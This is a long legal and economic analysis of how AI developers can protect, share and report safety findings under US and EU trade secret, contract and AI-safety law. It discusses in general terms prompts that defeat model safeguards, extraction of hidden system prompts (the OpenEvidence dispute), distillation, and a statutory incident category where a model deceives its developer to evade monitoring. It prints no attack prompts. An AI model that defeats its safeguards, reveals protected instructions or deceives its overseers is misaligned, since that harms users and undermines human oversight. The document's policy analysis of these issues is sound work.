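In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft* (1989), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that banned a cheap method of copying boat hulls by making a mould from a finished one. Bonito Boats had no patent on its hull. The Court held that a state may not give patent-like protection to an unpatented product on open sale. It added that reverse engineering often leads to significant technical advances.

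A further reason applies to safety findings. If A could stop B from repairing a flaw because A had found it first, B's users would remain exposed for as long as A liked.

However, a competitor that took A's detector in breach of a promise generally can't defend itself by showing that it could have reverse engineered the detector instead. But if competitors could quickly work out the design from A's product, the design is probably "readily ascertainable" and therefore not a protected secret.

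### What a released model reveals

Anyone who uses a model can see that it has safeguards and which requests it refuses. Ordinary use seldom reveals the data behind a safeguard or the alternatives that the developer rejected. A's four items are therefore exposed to very different degrees:

| Item | What outsiders can learn from the released model | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | That certain prompts work, if the outsider thinks of them | A's explanation of why they work |
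| The detector | That something blocks these requests, and roughly how often it makes mistakes | Its parameters, settings and training examples |
| The failed fixes | Almost nothing | What A tried and why it gave up |
| The test records | Failure rates of the released version, from the outsider's own tests | Results for unreleased versions and the experts' grades |

The flaw is the most exposed, because it affects every leading model and a competitor can find it without studying A's. A's repair may also reveal it. If A's model answers a request on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, an observant competitor may guess that A has found something.

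What others can work out also depends on how A releases its model. Most frontier developers run their models on their own servers, so users see only the answers. If A instead publishes its model's parameters, anyone can examine a safeguard that A trained into the model, but they still can't examine a separate detector that A keeps on its servers.

This exposure also means A gives up less by sharing. If competitors would probably discover the prompts in six weeks anyway, A loses at most a six-week lead by telling them now. The failed fixes could stay secret for years, so A has more to lose by sharing those.

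### Collecting answers on a large scale

Reverse engineering a hosted model means sending it requests, and a competitor could send millions. The closest US precedent on whether that is proper is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020). Compulife had a database of life insurance quotes and let the public look up individual quotes on its website. Its competitors hired a hacker, who used a program to collect 43 million of them, and then built a rival service, according to Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*

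The appeal court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret even though each quote was public. Proskauer's *Wholesale Scraping of Public Data May Be Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2020) explains that looking up quotes by hand would generally be proper, but automated collection of large parts of the database could be improper. Compulife had implicitly permitted people to take only as many quotes as a human could look up.

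In Compulife's case, the Eleventh Circuit drew on *du Pont v. Christopher*, a 1970 case in which photographers flew over an unfinished chemical plant whose layout could reveal a secret process (JD Supra's *Scraping Too Much Website Data May Be Trade Secret Misappropriation*). The flight was otherwise legal, but the judges found it improper because du Pont could not reasonably have been expected to put a roof over a building site. The Eleventh Circuit sent Compulife's case back to decide whether the defendants had used improper means. In 2024 it upheld a finding that they were liable, because they had taken so much of the database that they threatened Compulife's business (Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret*).

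*Compulife* would help A if a competitor used a program to copy a large collection of graded test conversations from a website where A let people view them one at a time. It is less helpful against a competitor that queries A's model through an API, because A charges its API customers for automated requests, so a limit based on what a human could do makes little sense. Tiwari also points out that the defendants in *Compulife* could not have collected the quotes without copying the order of Compulife's copyrighted code, which a paying API customer does not need to do.

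### Distillation

Distillation uses the same kind of access for a more ambitious purpose. People disagree about how wrong this is, but under current US law a developer would struggle to show that distillation alone is misappropriation.

The main difficulty is identifying the secret. The parameters of A's model may well be a trade secret, but the competitor's training produced its own parameters. A's answers are not secret, because A sends them to customers. In *Compulife* the database existed before the defendants copied it, whereas a distiller creates a new collection by choosing what to ask. A court could decide that collecting answers on this scale amounts to acquiring what the parameters contain, but that would go well beyond *Compulife*, and no court appears to have ruled on this.

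The claim could be stronger against a competitor that uses stolen passwords or opens accounts under false names, since misrepresentation is an improper means under the statute. This matters for the copying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began exchanging information about in April 2026, because fake accounts are a common allegation in such cases.

Copyright adds little protection, because US law requires a human author and so does not cover a model's answers as such. It does cover what A's staff write. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* describes a decision against ROSS, which trained a legal search tool on memos made with about 25,000 case summaries written by its competitor Thomson Reuters. ROSS argued that it had copied the summaries only as an intermediate step. The Third Circuit said such copying is justified only where it is necessary to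 reach unprotected material, and that ROSS had copied only because it was easier. B would face the same problem if it trained a product on test questions written by A's experts to save the time of writing its own.

Tiwari wants Congress to make large-scale extraction improper when its purpose is to replicate a competitor's model, with exceptions for legitimate research and benchmarking. The bills now before Congress deal only with foreign companies, so they would not affect a dispute between A and B.

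### Hidden instructions

A system prompt is a set of instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. It may contain safety rules, and users sometimes get a model to repeat it. The central question in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* was whether obtaining a prompt this way is reverse engineering or theft, but no court answered it.

OpenEvidence runs a model for medical professionals. In February 2025 it alleged that its competitor Pathway Medical had used stolen medical credentials to get access and then prompted the model to reveal its instructions. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway replied that querying a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Pathway also argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret.

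Doximity bought Pathway before the court ruled on those arguments. OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity over similar conduct, and in October 2025 it dropped its case against Pathway to pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence then abandoned its trade secret claims. A judge let it continue with claims for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, without deciding whether Doximity had done anything wrong (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*). In October 2026 the three companies told the court that they had agreed to settle (Manganis, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*, 2026).

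Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) treats it as an open question whether instructions that a model gives out can still be a trade secret. The answer probably depends on how the competitor got them. If any user can obtain the instructions by asking once, they are readily ascertainable and the developer has hardly taken reasonable measures to protect them. If a competitor has to lie about its identity and work for weeks to get past the developer's precautions, the trade secret claim is much more plausible. A can avoid most of the problem by keeping the detector's rules and thresholds in a separate program, so that the main model never receives them and can't repeat them.

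### What terms of service can add

The large developers use their terms of service to forbid some of what trade secret law allows. Typical terms ban customers from reverse engineering a model or training a competing one on its answers. A customer that breaks such a term may be liable for breach of contract even if it took no trade secret. US courts have enforced similar bans. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld a verdict against a software company that had reverse engineered a competitor's program, which the licence in the box prohibited.

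It is doubtful that the same breach also creates a trade secret claim. The federal definition of improper means includes breaking a duty of secrecy, but does not mention breaking a promise not to study a product. In the dispute over DVD copying, Justice Moreno of the Supreme Court of California wrote separately that no court had let a company use a consumer form contract to make reverse engineering an improper means. If he is right, A can sue the customer for breach of contract but cannot use the same term against someone who never agreed to it.

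Tiwari notes that a competitor could buy answers from a data broker or send its requests through an intermediary, and in either case might never have agreed to A's terms. A could try to sue the competitor for inducing a customer to breach them. Chatham Financial made a comparable complaint, alleging that a former customer had helped a rival copy its debt-management platform, and Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, let part of the case proceed.

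Copyright law may also override the terms. In the US it can displace state-law claims that merely duplicate its own rules about copying. Recent rulings conflict:

- In March 2026 a federal judge in California held that copyright law did not displace Reddit's claims against Anthropic for collecting users' posts to train Claude. Reddit's user agreement restricted commercial scraping, which she considered a different kind of obligation from those in copyright law. Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not* (2026) reports that she sent the case back to a state court.
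- In September 2026 Reddit's contract claim survived another challenge, according to National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026). Whether Anthropic broke the agreement is still undecided.
- In 2024 a different judge of the same federal court had dismissed similar claims by X against Bright Data, a company that collects web data. He reasoned that X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users.

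As with the posts, the company enforcing the terms usually owns no copyright in a model's answers. A defendant would therefore rely on the Bright Data decision, and A would rely on the Reddit rulings.

Breaking the terms is not necessarily a computer crime either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database he was entitled to use had not exceeded his authorised access, even though his purpose was forbidden. A distiller with a valid account can make the same argument, but a competitor that logs in with someone else's credentials cannot. That may be why OpenEvidence kept its computer fraud claim when it dropped its trade secret claim.

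The recitals to the EU trade secrets directive accept that a contract can forbid reverse engineering, but other laws may limit such contracts. Under the 2009 software directive, someone entitled to use a copy of a program may study how it works, and a contract cannot take this right away. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012). However, a customer who only sends requests to A's servers may not have a "copy".

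As soon as they suspect a breach, developers can close an account without going to court, as Anthropic did when it withdrew OpenAI's access to its API.

### When the recipient is already working on the same fix

Suppose B has almost finished its own detector when A offers to share one in confidence. Until B reads A's file, it can use anything it discovers, but after that it may use A's secret only as A allows. If B's finished detector resembles A's, A may suspect copying even if both teams had the same idea independently.

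B's risk depends mainly on what it plans to do with the detector. The Forum's terms let B use A's information to improve its own safeguards. B faces more risk if it also sells security software to banks, because A could then claim that a product B had planned for a year contains A's secret. This worry is realistic, since companies filed 1,552 federal trade secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than the year before, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026).

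A company is not liable for misappropriation merely because it possesses a competitor's secret. A court relied partly on this rule in February 2026 when it first dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI over engineers who had left xAI for OpenAI. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) adds that California does not let a claimant assume that employees who move to similar jobs will inevitably use what they know.

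xAI tried again, relying on a presentation about past work that an engineer named Li had given during his recruitment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* rejected that version in June 2026 for two reasons. xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing trade secrets. And even if it had, OpenAI had only received the information passively, while "acquisition" under the federal statute requires active conduct.

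The first slide of Li's presentation was labelled "confidential material". Judge Lin thought the interviewers might never have seen the slide, or might have taken the label to refer to Li's promise to keep quiet about his recruitment by OpenAI. She contrasted this with a case in which a report carried the name of the biotechnology company Genentech and the word "confidential", and the recipient was told not to show it to anyone.

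The order decided only whether xAI's allegations were sufficient, not what Li disclosed. The judge later refused to make xAI pay OpenAI's legal fees of about $1 million because xAI's claims, though inadequate, were not "objectively specious" (Konnath, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, 2026). xAI has appealed, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

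B would find it much harder to use OpenAI's defence. In a well-run exchange, A's name is on the file, the agreement labels the contents confidential, and B's engineers have agreed to receive them, so nobody at B could plausibly claim not to know that the information was A's and confidential. B would have to show, with the help of its records, that it did not use the information outside the agreed purpose.

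Before anyone at B opens A's file, B should save a dated copy of its own code, design notes and test results. It could leave the copy with an outside lawyer, so that A cannot later accuse B of backdating it. Suppose B started its detector on 3 March, received A's file on 20 April and released a product on 1 June. The saved copy would show everything B had by 19 April. A dispute would then concern only later changes, such as a blocking threshold B adopted on 25 April that happens to match A's. B therefore also needs a record of the tests that led it to that threshold.

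Good records help B because it is hard to trace whether a model was developed using someone else's secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how xAI could have proved that a stolen file or method had shaped OpenAI's models. This difficulty favours B, since the claimant must generally prove misappropriation. But if a court infers copying because B's product is similar, B cannot rebut the inference by pointing to billions of parameters that nobody can read. Separate teams help for the same reason, provided that B can show who saw what.

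The safest way for B to avoid a claim is to decline the information. A could give it that choice by first sending a short notice, containing no secrets, saying that it has found a flaw that affects most models and can supply the prompts, a detector and notes on three failed fixes. B could ask for the prompts, which it needs to repair its own model, and refuse the rest. Its engineers should not then press A's researchers for the missing details on a call. xAI's case lacked active requests of this kind, but they are central to a suit Apple filed against OpenAI in July 2026. Apple alleges that interviewers asked its employees to bring actual parts and design files. OpenAI may disprove this, but a record of such a request would be awkward for any recipient.

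Declining can reduce safety. If A's detector stops 95% of attacks and B's stops 80%, B lets through 15 more attacks in every 100 by declining. B's lawyers will tend to notice the legal risk before the loss of safety, because A would sue only over the former.

It would be better to use the agreement to reduce the risk. A could promise not to sue over anything B does to protect its own models, and let B continue projects it had recorded before the disclosure. B would still risk a lawsuit if it put A's detector into a product for banks, but it could read A's file without endangering its own safety work.

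### Researchers who probe models from outside

Academics and independent testers also look for flaws in released models. If one of them finds A's prompts by testing a public model, trade secret law does not stop her from publishing them. A would then lose its secret, even if all six Forum members had guarded it perfectly.

Other rules pose a greater risk to her. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which her research may require. The developer can close her account or, in principle, sue her. Computer fraud law is a smaller risk if she uses her own account honestly. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But that policy does not bind private claimants, and research on whether a model gives dangerous advice or treats groups unfairly may not count as security research.

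In 2024 several hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise legal protection and continued access to people who test models in good faith. That year the US Copyright Office recommended against a related exemption from the ban on bypassing technical locks, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms and not from copyright law. That is a fair description, since a researcher without an account cannot test a hosted model, whatever her legal rights.

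Some developers offer researchers permission, payment or early access in return for confidentiality. Confidentiality protects users while the developer repairs a flaw, but it also puts the researcher in B's position. If she reads A's file on the prompts and later finds a similar flaw in another company's model, A may say that her discovery came from the file. She should keep dated notes of her own work and refuse material she does not need. She should also ask for a term that lets her publish her own results after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, even if A has not repaired the flaw.

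## When must a finding be disclosed to government or the public?

A and its competitors can promise each other secrecy, but their agreement cannot override a law that requires one of them to report a finding. No general US law requires a developer to report every flaw it discovers. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws, and the EU has its own rules. If A tells a public body about a finding, A's rights afterwards depend largely on what that body promised beforehand.

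### Pesticide data and a broken promise

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Monsanto had to register a pesticide with the federal government before selling it, and registration required test data. The company had spent more than $23.6 million on data about health, safety and environmental effects, and it guarded the data closely because competitors would have found them valuable.

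Congress changed the rules twice, in 1972 and 1978, and the answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted each set of data:

| Date of submission | What the law then promised | Would use or disclosure under the 1978 rules be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about health and safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | No disclosure of trade secrets, and no use of them for another applicant without consent | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
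| From 1 October 1978 | Only the limited protection in the 1978 rules | No |

A "taking" is the government's seizure of private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay. The Court held that a trade secret can be such property, and that the owner loses that property when others are allowed to use the data, even if the data are still useful to the owner.

However, Monsanto also needed a reasonable expectation of secrecy. It had no such expectation for the latest data, because it knew the rules and submitted the data anyway in return for permission to sell its pesticides. For the oldest data, it relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal secrets without legal authority. The Court said the Act did not guarantee companies secrecy. Justice O'Connor disagreed, finding it strange that a company with good lawyers could rely on a promise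 of secrecy only if it appeared in the pesticide statute.

The middle period was different because the government had given an explicit guarantee. Monsanto could seek compensation for the agency's use of the data from that period, but it could not stop that use, and the Court left the 1978 law in force.

That law also contained an unusual scheme for sharing data. The company that first registered a new active ingredient had ten years of exclusive use of its data. For 15 years after most other data was submitted, other companies could rely on it only if they offered to pay, and an arbitrator set the price if the companies could not agree. After that, use was free. If repeating a study would cost a newcomer $3 million and an arbitrator sets the price of relying on it at $1 million, the newcomer saves $2 million and the first company recovers part of its costs. Congress wanted to avoid duplicate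 research and make it easier to enter the market. The Court accepted these aims as a public purpose, although the later applicants benefited most directly. It did not decide whether the arbitration was fair, since none had yet taken place.

The scheme is a possible model for compulsory sharing between AI developers. For a developer that wants to tell an agency something today, an express promise of confidentiality, made before the disclosure, offers much more protection than a general law against leaks.

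### Requests for government records

Journalists and competitors can ask for a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but one exemption covers trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop took in food-stamp payments. The lower courts had ordered the government to release the figures because disclosure would not cause the shops "substantial competitive harm".

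The Supreme Court rejected that test, which is not in the statute. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The three justices who partly dissented would have required proof of some harm.

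The decision could protect findings that fail trade secret law's value test. A's failure rates may have no independent economic value, but they are probably commercial information about a product, and A keeps them private. Sharing them in confidence with five competitors should not matter much, because the Court relied partly on a dictionary that describes confidential information as known only to "a limited few".

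The exemption allows an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. If A wants to warn the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, it should first get the centre's written promise to treat the material as confidential.

### What the state AI laws require

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaced an earlier version, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. Illinois was the third state to pass such a law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

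All three laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, called large frontier developers. The laws are mainly about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

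A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It does not have to publish the tests themselves.

Reports of "critical safety incidents" go to the authorities instead. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
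- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The details differ between the states:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and the attorney general |
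| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months.

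The public cannot obtain the incident reports through a records request, but officials may pass them to other parts of government. Officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before sharing a report, while those in New York may consider it. The states' annual reports can describe incidents only in anonymised, aggregated form, so a competitor with the same weakness might learn nothing useful from them.

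### What a developer may redact

The three laws have almost identical redaction clauses. A developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the original for five years.

The clause refers to the developer's own trade secrets, so it may not cover secrets that others have shared with the developer. Suppose B protects its next model with A's detector and has to describe its safeguards in public. B might be unable to redact the detector's design because the trade secret is A's, though B could probably argue that publishing it would help attackers. The sharing agreement should settle how much B may say about A's work.

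The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the developer to have an independent auditor, who must see the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. The developer then sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report, and even officials who ask for access are entitled only to a redacted version.

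### The EU rules

The EU AI Act gives regulators access to much information that the public does not see. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, when it asks. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also report serious incidents. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code, and to request only data that they strictly need.

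A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose release would weaken their safeguards. The Act still applies to developers that decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

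### The criticism that nobody checks redactions

The US laws let developers decide for themselves what to withhold from the public. Hattingh (2025) criticized this in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, when the state laws were still drafts. He warned that outsiders may need to know a genuine trade secret to understand a risk. The secret might be, for example, a new testing procedure that competitors could copy once they knew its basic idea. He also warned that because almost anything can arguably be a trade secret, a company can remove a passage for a less legitimate reason and claim to be protecting one.

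The enacted laws are weaker in one respect than the drafts Hattingh criticised. He says every draft except California's let the attorney general request the unredacted safety document. New York's redaction clause now requires only that the developer keep the original, and Illinois's access clause permits redactions. An attorney general could probably still demand the unredacted document in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

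The Illinois auditor is a partial safeguard against excessive redaction. The audit covers compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including its redaction rules, so an auditor could report that a developer had removed too much. But Hattingh doubted that a private auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to decide disputed trade secret claims.

He proposed two changes. First, a developer could not withhold information as a trade secret if the public needed that information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact it on other grounds, such as public safety. Second, developers would send their redactions to the attorney general with reasons. The attorney general could challenge a redaction after hearing from the developer, who could suggest another way to give the public the same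 information. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials review trade secret claims and let members of the public petition for a review.

This procedure would suit A's findings well. An official could read the prompts and confirm that A had removed them to keep them from attackers. If A had also removed the prompts' 40% success rate, the official could ask why. The public would see how often the prompts work, but not the prompts themselves.

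Hattingh also thinks states should act early, because the more firmly the law protects developers' secrets now, the more easily developers can claim later that they reasonably expected secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have revealed cigarette ingredients. The state had not explicitly promised secrecy, but the court found that tobacco companies reasonably expected it because the law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

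The risk is real, but Hattingh overstates it when he describes *Monsanto* as striking down part of the pesticide law. The Court held that the government might have to pay for breaking its promise. A state that ended redactions for future reports would also give developers notice, as Congress did in 1978. Its position would be weaker if it published old reports it had received under a promise of confidentiality.

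### Does forced publication discourage testing?

Developers can reply that a duty to publish test results gives them a reason not to run the tests. Suppose one developer runs an optional test and its model fails 40% of the time. A competitor that never ran the test has nothing to publish, so its model looks safer. Publication may also make engineers less candid in their records. An engineer who expects journalists to read her notes may write "further work needed" when she means that a fix is useless.

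Experience with pesticides gives this reply little support. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that Monsanto kept expanding its research and submitting data after the 1978 law allowed disclosure. But Monsanto could not sell a new pesticide without data, while an AI developer can often choose which tests to run. In the food-stamp case, the Court accepted that companies may need assurances of confidentiality before they will give the government useful information. U.S. cybersecurity and nuclear safety schemes also protect some voluntary reports for this reason.

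The reply is therefore strongest against a rule that makes developers publish whatever they happen to find. It is weaker if the law also requires the test, because a developer can't then look better by skipping it. The state laws are in between. A large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own published framework, so it cannot quietly drop a test it promised there, but it can write a less ambitious framework.

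Verified redaction would partly answer the objection, because engineers could write candidly if they knew that only an official would read the full record. It would not help a developer that mainly fears what the regulator will do with a bad result.

### What employees may report

An employee who thinks her company is hiding a danger may be able to report it even if the evidence is a trade secret. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), an individual is immune from federal and state trade secret claims if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include it in a court document filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, and cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who did not receive this notice.

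The immunity does not cover a disclosure to a newspaper or a competitor, and it does not excuse breaking into files that she had no right to open. She must also suspect a violation of law, so the immunity does not cover reporting a dangerous flaw that breaks no law.

California's law goes further on that last point. A frontier developer may not prevent certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them for doing so, even if nobody has broken the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. It applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overhears a conversation about the prompts would have to rely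 on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of violations.

If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation.

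Illinois's act has similar rules and adds the state's emergency agency to the list of recipients. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on other state law and the federal immunity.

The EU trade secrets directive protects a wider range of disclosures. Under Article 5, a court must reject a trade secret claim if the person revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, or was exercising freedom of expression, including media freedom. Workers may also tell their representatives what those representatives need to know to do their job. The directive does not limit these exceptions to reports made to officials, so a European engineer who went to a newspaper would have a better defence than an American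 one. She would still have to persuade a court that she had revealed misconduct and not just an unsolved technical problem.

These rules affect what terms a sharing agreement can include. If B makes its safety engineers promise to keep A's finding secret, the promise needs an exception for protected reports and should mention the federal immunity. A may want B to warn it before B makes a legally required report. But A should not demand a warning before an individual employee goes to the attorney general, because that could deter the reports that the law protects.

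### If A tells its competitors but not the authorities

If A sends the prompts to five competitors and tells no public body, this is probably lawful under the three state laws. A way of defeating safeguards is not in itself a critical safety incident, however serious it looks, because nobody has yet suffered harm and the model has not deceived A. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, since it covers only incidents.

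If someone uses the prompts to get expert help from A's model with a chemical weapon and injures 60 people, A would have to report the incident within 15 days in California or, once the other two laws are in force, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Its confidentiality agreement would not excuse it from reporting. If the attacker had used B's model instead, B would have to report the incident. The agreement should therefore let B report whatever the law requires about A's finding.

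All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits what A can say in public. Suppose A's website claims that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. A statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable at the time, but A could hardly rely on that defence if it repeated the claim after discovering the prompts. The same applies to B if it makes a similar claim after reading A's warning. B therefore has a strong reason either to fix its model quickly or to delay reading the warning.

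A may also have to include the finding in its next transparency report. If A tested the prompts as part of a catastrophic risk assessment for a new model, it must summarise the results when it releases the model. It could redact the prompts on public safety grounds, but it would struggle to justify removing every sign that the safeguards had failed.

In the EU, A might have to report the finding sooner, even if California requires no report at that point. A developer that has signed the code of practice must update its report to the AI Office if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. A family of prompts that defeats every safeguard could easily undermine that case, even before anyone misuses the prompts.

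One of A's safety engineers can report a finding to California's attorney general if she has reasonable cause to believe that A's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Prompts that produce working instructions for a biological weapon may well meet that standard, but prompts that only make the model swear would not. To rely on the federal immunity as well, she would need to suspect a violation, such as a misleading claim on A's website.

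## Why share when others get most of the benefit?

The law seldom forces A to report a finding, so A will usually share one only if it has its own reason to. But A bears the cost of sharing, while most of the benefit goes to competitors and the public.

Economists classify a good by whether one person's use leaves less for others, and by whether anyone can keep people from using it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply this classification to AI safety. It produces four types of good:

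| | Someone can exclude others | Nobody can exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| Use leaves less for others | Private good: an engineer's working hours | Common good: fish in the ocean |
| Use leaves as much for others | Club good: A's detector, shared in confidence with five competitors | Public good: a published testing method |

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes safety as a public good because any number of people can benefit from safe AI systems without paying. Even someone who has never used a chatbot is safer if chatbots refuse to help build weapons. A safety finding is different because company A can keep it secret. It becomes a public good if A publishes it, but if A shares it in confidence it becomes a club good, meaning that only the six companies can use it.

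A company can save money by waiting for others to do the safety research, which economists call free-riding. Blomquist and colleagues warn that markets may supply too little safety as a result. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that exploratory safety research has large upfront costs and suggests that companies may do too little of it. A club can reduce free-riding by making companies contribute before they receive anything.

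### Arrow's disclosure problem

Information is hard to sell because buyers do not know what it is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay. Arrow (1962) called this a "fundamental paradox" in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*.

Suppose A offers B its notes on the three failed fixes for $500,000. B asks which fixes they were. If A answers, B has most of what it was going to buy, but if A refuses, B has to guess what the notes are worth. Arrow thought buyers might rely on the average value of similar information in the past. B might then turn down an important warning because A's last few were minor.

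Arrow also pointed out that the problem would disappear if the seller kept property rights in the use of the information. A duty of confidence partly achieves this. B promises to use the notes only to decide whether it wants them. After reading them, B either accepts A's terms or does not use the contents. Hrdy writes that easing Arrow's problem is a key purpose of trade secret law, and that many believe the law partly succeeds.

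Trade secret protection cannot keep information completely secret. Arrow observed that using information reveals some of it, and that employees take it with them when they change jobs. If company A offers company B its notes on a failed fix, B may refuse to read them in case A later accuses it of copying. A detector is easier to sell, because A can let B send it 1,000 test prompts and see which ones it blocks, without revealing how it works. A cannot demonstrate a failed fix this way, because nearly all of its value is in the description.

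In a safety exchange, A usually expects findings in return rather than money. The same problem arises, because A cannot judge in advance whether B's findings will be worth as much as its own.

Even a perfect solution to the disclosure problem would leave a conflict that Arrow also identified: existing information does the most good when it is free to everyone, but giving it away provides no incentive to produce more. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) raises a similar concern that international safety projects might discourage leading developers from doing their own research.

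### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sharing a finding costs A $10 million. Each of the five competitors gains $6 million, and the public gains $20 million. A itself gains $3 million, because the finding makes accidents less likely and an accident at any developer hurts the whole industry.

| | Gain or loss ($ million) |
|---|---|
| A's cost of sharing | −10 |
| A's gain from fewer accidents | +3 |
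| Five competitors, at 6 each | +30 |
| The public | +20 |
| Total | +43 |

A loses $7 million by sharing, although the six companies together gain $23 million and everyone together gains $43 million. If A considers only its own profit, it will keep the finding to itself.

Suppose each of the six companies has a finding like this. If all six share, each gains $30 million from the others' findings and loses $7 million by sharing its own, for a net gain of $23 million. But if one company withholds its finding while the others share, it gains the full $30 million. Whatever the others do, a company is $7 million better off withholding. If every company reasons this way, none of them shares and they all miss out on the $23 million.

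A company with more to lose from an accident might share anyway. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors that benefit enough from a public good to provide it regardless of what others do. If preventing accidents elsewhere were worth $12 million to A instead of $3 million, A would gain $2 million by sharing, even if it received nothing in return.

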